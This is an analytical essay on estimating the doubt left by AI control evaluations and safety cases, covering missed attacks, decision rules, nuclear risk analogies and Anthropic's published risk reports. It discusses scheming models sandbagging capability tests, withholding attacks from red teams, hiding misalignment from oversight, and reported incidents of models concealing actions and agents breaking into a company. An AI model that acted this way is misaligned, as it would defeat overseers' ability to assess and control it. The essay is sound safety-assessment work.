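To validate the panel, the team gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known answers and all dating from after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the site's forecasters, and better calibrated. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The site's forecasters often had more recent information, which put the panel at a disadvantage.

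Good calibration on these questions is weak support for using the panel on a safety case. If 40% of the answers were yes, a forecaster who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any individual question. Performance on questions about world events may also be a poor guide to how well the panel can judge what happens inside an AI company.

The panel then estimated the probability of each of eight defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the safety case. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for a model that schemes and so defeats fine-tuning, was 19%. When the team ran the whole process ten times, the standard deviation for each defeater was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

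Barrett's team valued this reproducibility because it would let outsiders check a developer's figures. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. The team calls its results preliminary and would for now use human experts, alone or with help from models. For search and elicitation, positive controls are better than any panel's estimate because they measure how often the procedures work.

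### Adding a second argument

Barrett's team suggests that separate arguments for the same claim could make high confidence easier to reach. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. If the legs are independent, the combined doubt is the product of the doubts about each leg, as with two independent red teams.

Suppose the developer also argues that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. The analyst thinks this second argument has a 20% chance of failing. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that both fail is 34% × 20%, or about 7%.

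But both arguments assume that the developer elicited the model's full ability. If the model was sandbagging, it could look harmless in the ability tests and attack badly in the control evaluation. Suppose an elicitation failure, with its 10% probability, would defeat both arguments, and their other weaknesses are unrelated. The control evaluation's remaining doubt, from search and deployment, is 27%. The second argument's remaining doubt is 11%, because 10% of its original 20% came from elicitation. The chance that both arguments fail is then

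10% + 90% × 27% × 11% ≈ 13%

This is nearly twice the figure for independent arguments. Even if the developer removed every other weakness from both, the doubt would still be 10%.

Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed a similar case in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, for software in a safety system that should fail less than once in 1,000 uses. One leg of the argument was a series of tests without a failure. The other was a formal verification that the software matched its specification, the document that sets out what the software should do. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the verification to the tests cut the doubt by two-thirds.

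The two legs of the argument, verification and testing, were not independent, because a wrong specification could undermine both. The verification was only as good as the specification. The tests relied on an oracle, the means of judging whether the software gave the right answer, and people with the wrong specification are more likely to build a faulty oracle. Littlewood and Wright therefore warn against assuming that two legs with 90% confidence each give 99% confidence together.

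They also found that a second leg can reduce confidence even when its result is entirely favourable. In an invented example based on their assumptions, 900 of 1,000 systems have a correct specification. Of these, 90 are flawless, 720 have minor faults but are safe enough, and 90 are dangerous. The other 100 systems have a wrong specification, and 50 of them are dangerous. The tests catch every dangerous system with a correct specification, but none of the dangerous ones with a wrong specification. So 910 systems pass, and 50 of them, or 5.5%, are dangerous.

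Now the developer verifies the systems that passed. With a correct specification, only the 90 flawless systems pass. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that any system will pass verification against a wrong specification, so all 100 systems with a wrong specification pass too. Of the 190 systems that pass both checks, 50 are dangerous, which raises the doubt from 5.5% to 26%. The doubt rises because a system that passes verification is much more likely to have a wrong specification, which makes its test results worthless.

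Littlewood and Wright do not say whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. A similar problem could arise in a control evaluation if two red teams use the same automated judge. If the second team reports no successes when a few would be normal, this may be a sign that the judge is missing them.

### Implausible answers

Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, examined 12 proposed ways of calculating confidence in a safety case. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they object that proponents usually show one example with a plausible result instead of testing their methods in controlled experiments or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway changed the examples slightly and got results that made little sense.

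In one example, a system's safety depended on engineers having found all its hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list of hazards from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A control evaluation depends on the red team's list of attacks in the same way, so if a method had this flaw, the possibility of a missed attack would barely affect the calculated confidence.

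The average confidence across a set of claims can change with how the claims are divided. If a conclusion depends on one claim with 95% confidence and one with 50%, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the first claim into ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids such results because an assessor must accept the argument's logic before calculating anything. Nobody would accept an argument based on a list of hazards that was almost certainly incomplete. They also multiply by the confidence in the list, so reducing that confidence from 99.9% to 85% lowers confidence in safety from 89.9% to 76.5%. As for the averages, they think an assessor would have less confidence in each smaller claim than in the original one.

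Their method can still give strange answers. In one of their examples, tests give 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated inspection of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, gives a combined doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. They then multiply that confidence by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are different enough, and get just under 90%. This is lower than the 95% from the tests alone, although nothing in the example suggests that the inspection gave any reason to doubt the tests.

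More importantly, the reply does not provide the experiments or historical comparisons that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Practitioners also have doubts. Barrett's team cites interviews by Diemert, Shortt and Weber with 19 people who work on safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't claim the final number is precise, and they and Barrett's team see more value in comparisons. In the seven-day example, resolving a doubt about the monitoring would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving a doubt about whether managers would shut the model down would raise it only to 20%. An assessor can use this comparison to decide which problem to work on first, even if none of the three percentages is accurate.

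In the control example, halving the search doubt would reduce the combined doubt from 34% to 27%, while halving either of the others would reduce it to 31%. If the doubts are independent, halving the largest one always helps most, so this ranking would hold despite large errors in the inputs. The combined figure is more sensitive to such errors, and would be 18% if all three doubts were really half as large and 60% if they were twice as large. A developer who needs an absolute risk estimate should report a range like this alongside the 34%.

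### Counting doubts instead

Some engineers avoid probabilities. In eliminative argumentation, an assessor lists the defeaters for a safety case (reasons to doubt it) and removes them one at a time, by finding evidence against them or changing the system. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) helped to develop this approach. The result is a count, such as nine of twelve defeaters removed, which does not mean the safety case has a 75% chance of being right.

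Barrett's team describes three kinds of defeater. The first is a reason to think a claim is false, such as an outside group demonstrating a stronger attack. The second is a reason to distrust the evidence for the claim, such as a finding that the judge marked some successful attacks as failures. The third is a reason the claim may not follow even if the evidence is sound, such as the red team never having had access to a tool that the deployed model will have.

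A count of the defeaters, or reasons for doubt, that have been removed is easy to check and doesn't require anyone to invent a probability, but it treats every defeater as equally important. If nine out of twelve have been removed, the remaining three might be trivial, or one of them might be a whole type of attack that nobody has tested. A developer could also improve the count to 29 out of 32 by listing 20 minor defeaters and removing them all. The count also leaves out defeaters that nobody has thought of, which are the most important ones for a missed attack.

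*Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution* (2016) turns the count of removed defeaters into a probability distribution, whose width shows the uncertainty. Removing four of five defeaters would give a wider distribution than removing 40 of 50. But the distribution still gives every defeater equal weight, so it can't replace an estimate of u.

An analyst who does estimate u can use the list to check that the three doubts cover each defeater. Barrett's team leaves open whether removing a defeater should make an assessor more confident than before anyone raised it, or only as confident. The answer depends on what the earlier estimate included. The 10% deployment doubt already allows for a route that lacks a safeguard, so an audit that finds no such route should lower it. A problem that the analyst had never considered should first raise the doubt, and solving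 it may only bring the doubt back to where it was.

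## Carrying the doubt into the overall risk estimate

Every term in the risk formula now has a value. In the running example, the probability of scheming, s, is 10%, and the red team's best measured success rate, m, is 1%. The probability that the evaluation is incomplete, u, is 34%, and the success rate in that case, h, is 30%. A scheming model's expected success rate is therefore

66% × 1% + 34% × 30% = 10.9%

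Multiplying by 10% gives an overall risk of 1.1%. A developer who assumed the evaluation had found the best attack would report 0.1%. Attacks that the evaluation may have missed account for 94% of the expected success rate.

Nobody can measure h, so a cautious analyst might set it to 100%. This gives an upper bound of 3.5%, provided the values of s and u are right. The table shows how the overall risk changes with u and h. The rows for u = 18% and u = 60% show the risk if the doubts about search, elicitation and deployment were all half as large or twice as large, respectively.

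| Probability that the evaluation is incomplete (u) | h = 5% | h = 30% | h = 60% | h = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 18% | 0.17% | 0.62% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 34% | 0.24% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 60% | 0.34% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |

Even the most favourable combination below the top row gives 1.7 times the face-value figure.

### Why scheming raises the doubt

Only a scheming model contributes to this risk, so u has to be the probability that the evaluation is incomplete if the model is scheming. The 10% elicitation doubt is only partly such an estimate, because it includes causes such as poor tools and tight budgets, which affect honest models just as much, and barely accounts for a schemer's motive to hide its ability.

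Suppose an analyst thinks a scheming model has an 80% chance of holding back, and that fine-tuning would fail to restore the hidden ability half the time. The chance that elicitation fails for a scheming model is then 40%, even if it is only 10% for models in general. For example, 1,000 models might include 100 schemers and 900 honest models, with elicitation failing for 40 of the schemers and 60 of the honest ones. Multiplying the overall rates of scheming and failed elicitation, both 10%, would predict only ten schemers for which elicitation fails, instead of 40.

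With the elicitation doubt at 40% and the other two doubts unchanged, u rises from 34% to 56% and the overall risk rises from 1.1% to 1.7%. The 80% may be too high, since current models showed little tendency to hold back in the experiments described earlier. If it were 30%, the elicitation doubt would be 15% and the overall risk 1.2%.

Scheming could also weaken the search. If the red team asks the suspect model to suggest attacks, the model may withhold its best ones. If this reduced the detection probability from 90% to 80%, the search doubt would rise from 19% to 32%. With the 40% elicitation doubt, u would be 63% and the risk 1.9%. The developer can avoid this part of the problem by using other models for the search.

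The calculations below keep u at 34%, so they may well understate the risk.

### Ten attempts instead of one

Suppose the model makes ten serious attempts instead of one, and nobody reacts when an attempt fails. An analyst might apply the expected success rate of 10.9% to each attempt and conclude that the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.109)¹⁰, or 68%.

That would be a mistake, because it treats each attempt as if chance decided afresh whether the evaluation was complete. If the red team missed a stronger attack, that attack is available on all ten attempts. If there was nothing to miss, it is available on none. The attempts share one unknown success rate, so the analyst should work out each case separately and then average:

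- If the evaluation is complete, ten attempts at 1% give a 9.6% chance of at least one success.
- If it is incomplete, ten attempts at 30% give a 97% chance.

Weighting these by 66% and 34% gives 39%. If s is 10%, the overall risk from ten attempts is 3.9%, compared with 6.8% from the mistaken calculation. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent once the success rate is fixed.

In other systems, the same mistake makes the risk look too low. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook, gives the example of a system with two identical valves that fails only if neither valve opens. Engineers put the average chance that a valve fails at 0.15%, but they are unsure of the true rate, which is the same for both valves. Squaring the average gives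 about 2.3 system failures in a million. Squaring each possible rate and then averaging gives 6 in a million, 2.7 times as many, because if one valve is worse than expected, so is the other.

A shared unknown rate makes it more likely that every attempt turns out the same way. This raises the risk of an accident with the valves, which requires two failures. It lowers the developer's risk, because a single successful attack is enough to cause harm, and the chance that all ten attempts fail is 61% instead of 32%.

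Over a hundred attempts, the average chance of at least one success rises to 76%, because that chance is 63% even if the evaluation is complete.

### When a failed attempt is caught

Developers would normally respond if they caught a model attacking them. In the table below, the model makes up to ten attempts, but the developer shuts it down permanently after the first one that someone notices.

| Share of failed attempts that someone notices | Chance that the model succeeds, if it schemes | Overall risk |
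|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 31% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.7% |
| All | 10.9% | 1.1% |

If the developer notices every failure, the model in effect has one attempt, and the risk is the same as in the original calculation.

The table assumes that failures are equally easy to notice whether or not the red team knew about the attack, but monitoring may work less well on an attack nobody has thought of. If someone notices 50% of failures when the evaluation is complete but only 10% when it isn't, the chance of success is 29% instead of 17%.

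A developer who catches an attempt and keeps the model running faces a much higher risk than before. Unless the alarm was false, s is now close to 100%. The failed attempt is also mild evidence that the evaluation was complete, because an attempt fails 99% of the time if it was and 70% of the time if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, u falls from 34% to 27%, and the expected success rate of the next attempt falls from 10.9% to 8.7%. But because the model is almost certainly scheming, the overall risk from that attempt is also about 8.7%, eight times what it was before the first.

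The developer could fix the weakness that the model tried and failed to exploit, but the fix would reduce the risk only if it also stopped whatever the model tried next.

### Choosing a decision rule

Suppose the developer will deploy the model only if the risk is at most 1%. Whether the model passes depends on how the developer summarises the uncertainty.

| Rule | Figure to compare with the 1% threshold |
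|---|---|
| Take the measured rate at face value | 0.1% |
| Apply a tenfold safety margin to the measured rate | 1.0% |
| Use the expected risk | 1.1% |
| Use the 95th percentile of the success rate | 3.0% |
| Assume any missed attack always works | 3.5% |
| Assume there is a missed attack and it always works | 10% |

Drouin and colleagues recommend comparing the mean, which is the expected risk, with the regulator's limit. US nuclear safety goals are meant for comparison with means, and a mean reflects the whole distribution, including its unlikely high values. They cite a 1997 Commission paper which found that the mean in a typical nuclear analysis falls around the 70th to 80th percentile, so the true value is more likely to be below the mean than above it. The same is true in the running example, where there is a 66% chance that the success rate is 1%, far below the mean of 10.9%.

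A high percentile can give odd results, even though it sounds more cautious. If the success rate can only be 1% or 30%, the 95th percentile is 30% when u is above 5% and 1% when u is below 5%. Reducing u from 50% to 10% would therefore leave the estimate unchanged, while reducing it from 6% to 4% would make the model appear thirty times safer. A smoother distribution would make the jump less abrupt, but the estimate still wouldn't reflect how high the success rate could be beyond the chosen percentile.

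If an analyst always assumes the full worst case, in which the evaluation missed an attack that never fails, the risk equals s whatever the red team found. A developer who used this rule would have no reason to run the evaluation.

A tenfold margin nearly matches the expected risk here, but only by coincidence. If better safeguards cut the known attack's success rate to 0.1% and did nothing about unknown attacks, the risk estimate with the tenfold margin would fall to 0.1%, while the expected risk would still be 1.03%. Multiplying m can't account for missed attacks, because the risk they add doesn't shrink when m does. Adding a fixed margin to the success rate works better, and in this example that margin would be u × h, or 10.2 percentage points.

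The threshold should depend on the size of the harm. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For AI that could threaten humanity's survival, he suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. With s at 10% and h at 30%, u would have to be below about 1 in 300,000 to meet that limit. No practical number of planted weaknesses could justify a figure that low, so a developer facing harm on that scale would need much stronger grounds than a control evaluation.

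Because different rules can lead to different conclusions about the same evaluation, developers should choose one before they see the results. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, has a similar requirement. Signatories must describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk, including risk tiers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they then estimate the probability and severity of each risk and compare the results with these predefined tiers.

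The estimate can also determine how closely reviewers examine the evaluation. According to Drouin and colleagues, the Commission's staff ask for more justification as the mean approaches the limit. The staff ask for the least when the mean is about a tenth of the limit or lower. When it is just below or just above the limit, they expect extra protective measures and would probably audit the analysis. With a limit of 1%, the face-value figure of 0.1% would qualify for the lightest review, while 1.1% would probably lead to an audit.

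### Where further work would help most

Halving the success rate of the best known attack would reduce the overall risk only from 1.09% to 1.05%. Halving any of the other three terms would cut it roughly in half, to 0.54% for s, 0.59% for u and 0.58% for h. A developer whose evaluation already shows a low success rate should therefore put little more effort into stopping the known attack, unless the fix would also stop unknown ones.

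Nuclear analysts have standard measures for ranking the parts of a system. One is the share of the risk that would disappear if a part never failed. In the example, removing the search doubt would eliminate 40% of the risk, while removing either the elicitation or the deployment doubt would eliminate just under 20%. Another is how many times greater the risk would be if the part were certain to fail. This is 2.8 for all three doubts, because any one failure makes the evaluation incomplete. Search is therefore the best place to look for improvements, but the developer also needs to keep the other two doubts from getting much worse.

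Testing the team on more planted weaknesses might bring the risk estimate below the threshold. The team has found 17 of 18 so far. If it found all of another 20, the search doubt would fall from 19% to about 10% and the overall risk to 0.9%. But on the assumptions behind Laplace's rule, the chance of finding all 20 is only 23%, and if the team missed two, the estimate would not change. Even a lower estimate would not make the system itself safer, which happens when the team finds a real attack and the developer fixes the weakness behind it.

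### Omitted scenarios in nuclear risk analysis

Nuclear regulators have dealt with missing scenarios for decades. A probabilistic risk assessment of a power plant combines the failure rates of its parts to estimate risks such as the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The assessment itself describes some of the uncertainty, the part that comes from randomness. Drouin and colleagues divide the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty, and treat each differently. The table adds a counterpart from control evaluations for each type.

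| Uncertainty | Nuclear example | Counterpart in control | Treatment in nuclear analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The failure rate of a pump | The known attack's success rate, after a limited number of trials | Put a probability distribution on the value and carry it through to the result |
| Model | How a pump's seals behave when cooling stops | Whether a schemer would make one attempt or many | Repeat the calculation with other plausible assumptions |
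| Completeness, known omission | No analysis of earthquakes | A tool missing from the test | Extend the analysis, or show that the omission can't matter |
| Completeness, unknown omission | A way of failing that nobody has recognised | An attack nobody has thought of | Rely on layers of protection, safety margins and monitoring |

To show that a known omission can't matter, engineers can calculate an upper bound on its contribution to the risk, which must combine the worst credible outcome with the highest credible frequency. They can also leave out scenarios that contribute very little. Drouin and colleagues suggest that each omitted accident sequence should account for less than 1% of the core-damage frequency from a given hazard, and all of them together for less than 5%. Without the combined limit, an analyst could divide a serious scenario into many small ones and discard them all.

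Evaluators could use a similar rule for attacks they decide not to test. Suppose a developer leaves out 20 kinds of attack because each has only a 0.5% chance of being materially stronger than the best one tested. Each omission seems reasonable, but together they could raise u by as much as 10 percentage points.

The handbook sets no probability for unknown omissions. Drouin and colleagues argue that no analysis can address an unknown failure mechanism, so the plant's protection against it has to come from outside the analysis. *A Note on Probability Quantification for Protective System Efficacy Analysis* (2022) agrees that designers have long relied on layers of protection against such failures. It criticises a US law that favours risk assessment in licensing advanced reactors, because these assessments ignore unknown failure modes and there is little operating experience to reveal them.

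Sornette and colleagues point out that the standard analysis treats a nuclear plant as essentially closed off from its surroundings and neglects cascades, in which one failure sets off others. Its uncertainty ranges cover only parameter uncertainty, meaning variation in the data. Experience with existing reactors suggests that these omissions matter. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) cites a claim by Downer and Ramana that experts normally underestimate the risk of catastrophic accidents because reactors usually fail in ways nobody anticipated. If catastrophic failures happened once in a million reactor-years, as some have estimated, the chance of seeing even one in the 15,000 reactor-years so far would have been only 1.5%.

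The nuclear approach carries over only partly to AI. Monitoring is less reliable against a model that waits for a good opportunity, but layers of protection are more promising. An extra safeguard that stopped half of all unknown attacks would reduce h to 15% and the overall risk to about 0.6%. To decide whether the extra layer is enough, the developer still needs to estimate u. Control evaluators have some evidence for such an estimate from broken safeguards and planted weaknesses.

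### Invented numbers

Many of the inputs to the 1.1% are judgements, so a critic could say that the calculation only makes guesswork look like measurement. People in other fields often decline to give probabilities in this situation. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) notes that the UK's National Grid doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios for the future of energy. Designing a set of scenarios that covers every possible outcome is often difficult, and even with a complete set, judging how likely each one is can be extremely hard.

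*Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024) proposes a compromise that scores how plausible each outcome is from 0 to 1, without requiring the scores to add up to 1. If no outcome fully fits the model's rules, the shortfall goes into a category called "unsure", which gets 0.3 if the best-supported outcome scores 0.7. A developer could similarly publish the measured success rate of 1% along with a score for everything the evaluation might not have covered. This would be more candid than publishing the success rate alone, but anyone deciding whether to deploy the AI would still have to choose how much weight to give the "unsure" score.

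A developer who leaves u out of the calculation to avoid inventing a number is still assuming that u is zero, because multiplying s by m gives the same answer as the full formula with u set to zero. Zero is one of the hardest values to defend. Price answers a similar objection about catastrophic risks from AI. He says the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, and that people have to work with them whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

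His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. They had no large statistical trials to support their estimate, but ignoring it when deciding whether to launch would have made the shuttle look a thousand times safer.

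This is a good reply to the claim that developers should leave u out, but it doesn't make 1.1% a precise estimate. The developer can reduce the dependence on a precise u by working out how large u would have to be to change the decision. For a risk threshold T, that value is

(T/s − m)/(h − m)

The critical value of u is 14% at a threshold of 0.5%, 31% at 1%, and 66% at 2%. Whether u is 25% or 45%, the model fails at a threshold of 0.5% and passes at 2%, so a developer using either threshold doesn't need to know which value is right. At 1%, the estimate of 34% is too close to 31% to show whether the model passes, and the developer should either get better evidence or treat the model as having failed. The test is worth repeating with other values of s and h. If h were 60%, for instance, the critical value of u at a threshold of 1% would fall from 31% to 15%.

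### Whether a generous test already covers the doubt

Some developers might argue that the measured rate is already too high because of the red team's advantages, such as access to the security procedures, retries and help from other AI systems. On this view, adding an allowance for missed attacks would count the same caution twice.

However, an inflated m can't offset the missed-attack term. Even if the known attack would never work for the real model, the overall risk would fall only from 1.09% to 1.02%. Similarly, Drouin and colleagues explain that an analysis of nuclear plant pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches doesn't provide an upper bound if a smaller or larger break could have a worse outcome. Making the analysis more pessimistic about 10-inch breaks would not fix this.

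The argument is stronger if the red team's advantages reduce u. These advantages may have helped the team find more attacks, but the team presumably also had them when it searched for the planted weaknesses, so its detection rate already includes that benefit. They could still reduce u if some of the strategies the team missed work only for an attacker with the same advantages. If this were true in a quarter of the incomplete cases, u would fall from 34% to about 26% and the overall risk would fall to 0.84%, which is below the 1% threshold.

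A developer who wants to claim this reduction should test it. The red team could rerun its known strategies without the security documents, the retries or the outside help, and record how far each success rate falls. A large drop across many different strategies would be some evidence that undiscovered strategies also depend on these advantages. The evidence would be weaker for a model that works on the company's own code, because the model might learn much of what the red team learned from the documents through that work.

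## How published risk reports treat the doubt

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe, and states the results in words rather than as a figure like the 1.1% in the running example. The series began in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because they were describing the risk as they saw it, without claiming to have kept it below a limit chosen in advance. Bowman says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

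The table shows how Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models since then.

| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, "Model 2" | Low |

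In April, Anthropic still rated the risk "very low" but considered it higher than before. It had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions of Mythos Preview had actively hidden what they were doing. Anthropic didn't think this made serious harm significantly more likely. The rating doesn't show whether the risk had grown by 10% or tenfold.

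According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its risk rating to "low" in August. It believed its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because its overall uncertainty had increased. Ord and colleagues recommended this correction for safety reports, and Anthropic applied it to a verbal rating rather than a number.

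Anthropic applied its correction to the final rating, so readers can't see which part of the argument the incidents weakened. In the running example, an analyst who doubled the deployment doubt from 10% to 20% because of such incidents would raise u, the probability that the evaluation is incomplete, from 34% to 42%, and the overall risk from 1.1% to 1.3%. Another analyst could dispute the doubling, or argue that the incidents should also have raised the other doubts.

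### How Anthropic breaks down the harm

In the August report, Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations after allowing for whatever its safeguards prevent. A computation counts as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. It must also be capable of influencing the model's output, though nobody needs to be able to observe it. The total has three parts:

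total harm = harm through listed pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from engineered misalignment

Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI put into a model on purpose. The other two parts cover misalignment that arises by accident. Anthropic lists eight ways this could lead to catastrophe, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research, copying itself to outside computers or undermining decisions in a major government.

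For the listed pathways, Anthropic separates misalignment it has reason to think exists from misalignment it doesn't know about. It then divides severe unknown misalignment into a pervasive kind, which would appear across a broad range of inputs, and a kind that appears only in particular contexts. The expected harm from each is

probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

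The August report contains eight numbered claims, several of which rate these factors.

| Misalignment | Probability or expected harm | Will Anthropic prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |

None of the claims includes an estimate of how much harm pervasive misalignment would do if it existed. This factor plays much the same role as h, the success rate if the evaluation is incomplete.

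The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes the "somewhat likely" in the second row, arguing that if pervasive misalignment has escaped detection, the safeguards have probably failed to stop it too. The objection is sound as a matter of probability, because each factor in the product has to assume that the earlier bad outcomes have occurred. If a safeguard prevents 90% of harm from misaligned models in general but only 40% from those whose misalignment nobody noticed, the product should use the 40% figure. For the same reason, u is conditional on scheming.

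### Pathways that nobody listed

The term for unlisted pathways is Anthropic's closest equivalent to a missed attack. Under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", Anthropic argues that this term is low because it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of. For each of the eight, it also argues either that the pathway is unlikely or that Anthropic's safeguards would stop the harm in time.

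This is an argument from a failed search, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose there was initially a 50% chance that some serious pathway lay outside the obvious ones. If Anthropic's staff would have found such a pathway 80% of the time, their failure to find one lowers that chance to 17%. If they would have found it only 30% of the time, the chance is still 41%. Both detection rates are hypothetical, and the argument for the claim includes no measured rate.

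*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises the concern that misaligned aims could spread from one running copy of a model to others after release. Redwood found that companies had not discussed this risk for particular models, except in Anthropic's report on Mythos. This is some evidence that companies' lists can leave out plausible pathways, but it also suggests that Anthropic's search is better than most.

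thezvi is less favourable, pointing out that Anthropic's threat model concentrates on intentional harm. He argues that when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, most of the damage, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, was incidental to something else they were trying to do. Anthropic could reply that the incident was far from a catastrophe, but it still shows that a list of deliberate acts of sabotage can describe serious failures poorly.

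His main objection is that good defences against eight known pathways are weak evidence about a ninth, because the people who built the defences had the list. The eight would be a fair test only if the builders had not seen them. Evaluators could run such a test with positive controls. An outside group could write new pathways without showing them to the safeguards' designers, then check how many the existing safeguards would stop.

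Comparing lists would also help. If an outside group independently listed ten pathways and six matched Anthropic's eight, the capture–recapture estimate would be about 13 pathways in total, with one on neither list. If only three matched, the estimate would be about 27, with 12 on neither list. As with red teams, the estimate would be too low if both groups had learned from the same papers.

### Whether the parts add up

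Anthropic rates the risk from the listed pathways as very low and the other two parts of the total as low. None of the parts can be negative, so by these ratings the total risk was at least "low" before Anthropic made any adjustment for uncertainty.

thezvi makes this point about engineered misalignment. Anthropic argues that it would be hard to plant a capable hidden flaw in a model without anyone noticing, and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. He replies that somebody could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause far more harm than they intended. Even if Anthropic is right, its rating for this part is "low", so he strongly disagrees that the arguments still support "very low" overall.

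Charitably, Anthropic may have meant "very low" to describe only the listed pathways, or used "low" more loosely for the individual parts than for the total. Nobody can check either reading because, as he notes, the ratings have no strict definitions. If the listed pathways carried a risk of 0.05% and each of the other parts 0.3%, the total would be 0.65%, and more than 90% of it would come from outside the analysis of the eight pathways. The missed-attack term also dominates the total in the running example.

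### The claim about covert capabilities

Many of Anthropic's arguments use the fact that nobody has seen a particular kind of misalignment. This is good evidence only if the model is unable to hide such misalignment. Anthropic therefore begins by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on to assess and control them.

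The evidence comes mainly from models doing badly on tests that require them to reason without writing it down, keep something out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions or misbehave only on selected occasions. A model with strong covert capabilities might do badly on these tests on purpose, so the evidence partly depends on the claim it is meant to support. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's concern that models may understand its testing and monitoring better than its researchers believe.

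Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its claim that the model lacks strong covert capabilities were false. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that there is a 25% chance, before anyone looks, that a model is severely misaligned. Anthropic would notice the misalignment 95% of the time if the model lacks strong covert capabilities, and never if it has them. If Anthropic notices nothing, an analyst who is certain that the model lacks these capabilities should lower the probability of severe misalignment to 1.6%. An analyst who gives the model a 15% chance of having them should lower it to 6%, and nearly four fifths of that 6% comes from the case where the model can hide its misalignment.

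The word "unlikely" could easily cover a 15% chance. Anthropic rates severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and readers will differ on whether that term covers a 6% chance.

Anthropic supports that rating with four arguments. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits of the model's behaviour, each suggest that the misalignment is unlikely. Experiments with training meant to produce misaligned models and a review of how the company trained the models in question each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic combines these into "very unlikely" without stating a rule for doing so.

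Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 25%. If the four arguments were independent, multiplying the doubts about each would give 0.06%. If a single fault could defeat all four, the doubt might be no lower than 10%, which is 160 times as high. The arguments from earlier models and from the alignment assessment both assume that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment, so they would probably fail together if the model could hide it. The answer should lie between the two figures, but readers can't tell from the words where Anthropic put it.

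### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these assessments and usually agrees with their conclusions more than with their arguments. Bowman and colleagues report that METR and an internal review team both agreed with the risk level the pilot assigned but doubted some of its reasoning and evidence.

METR agreed that the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 would substantially enable a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment's sensitivity, which is how often it would detect misalignment that was present. METR thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, and took them as a sign that similar ones could remain undetected.

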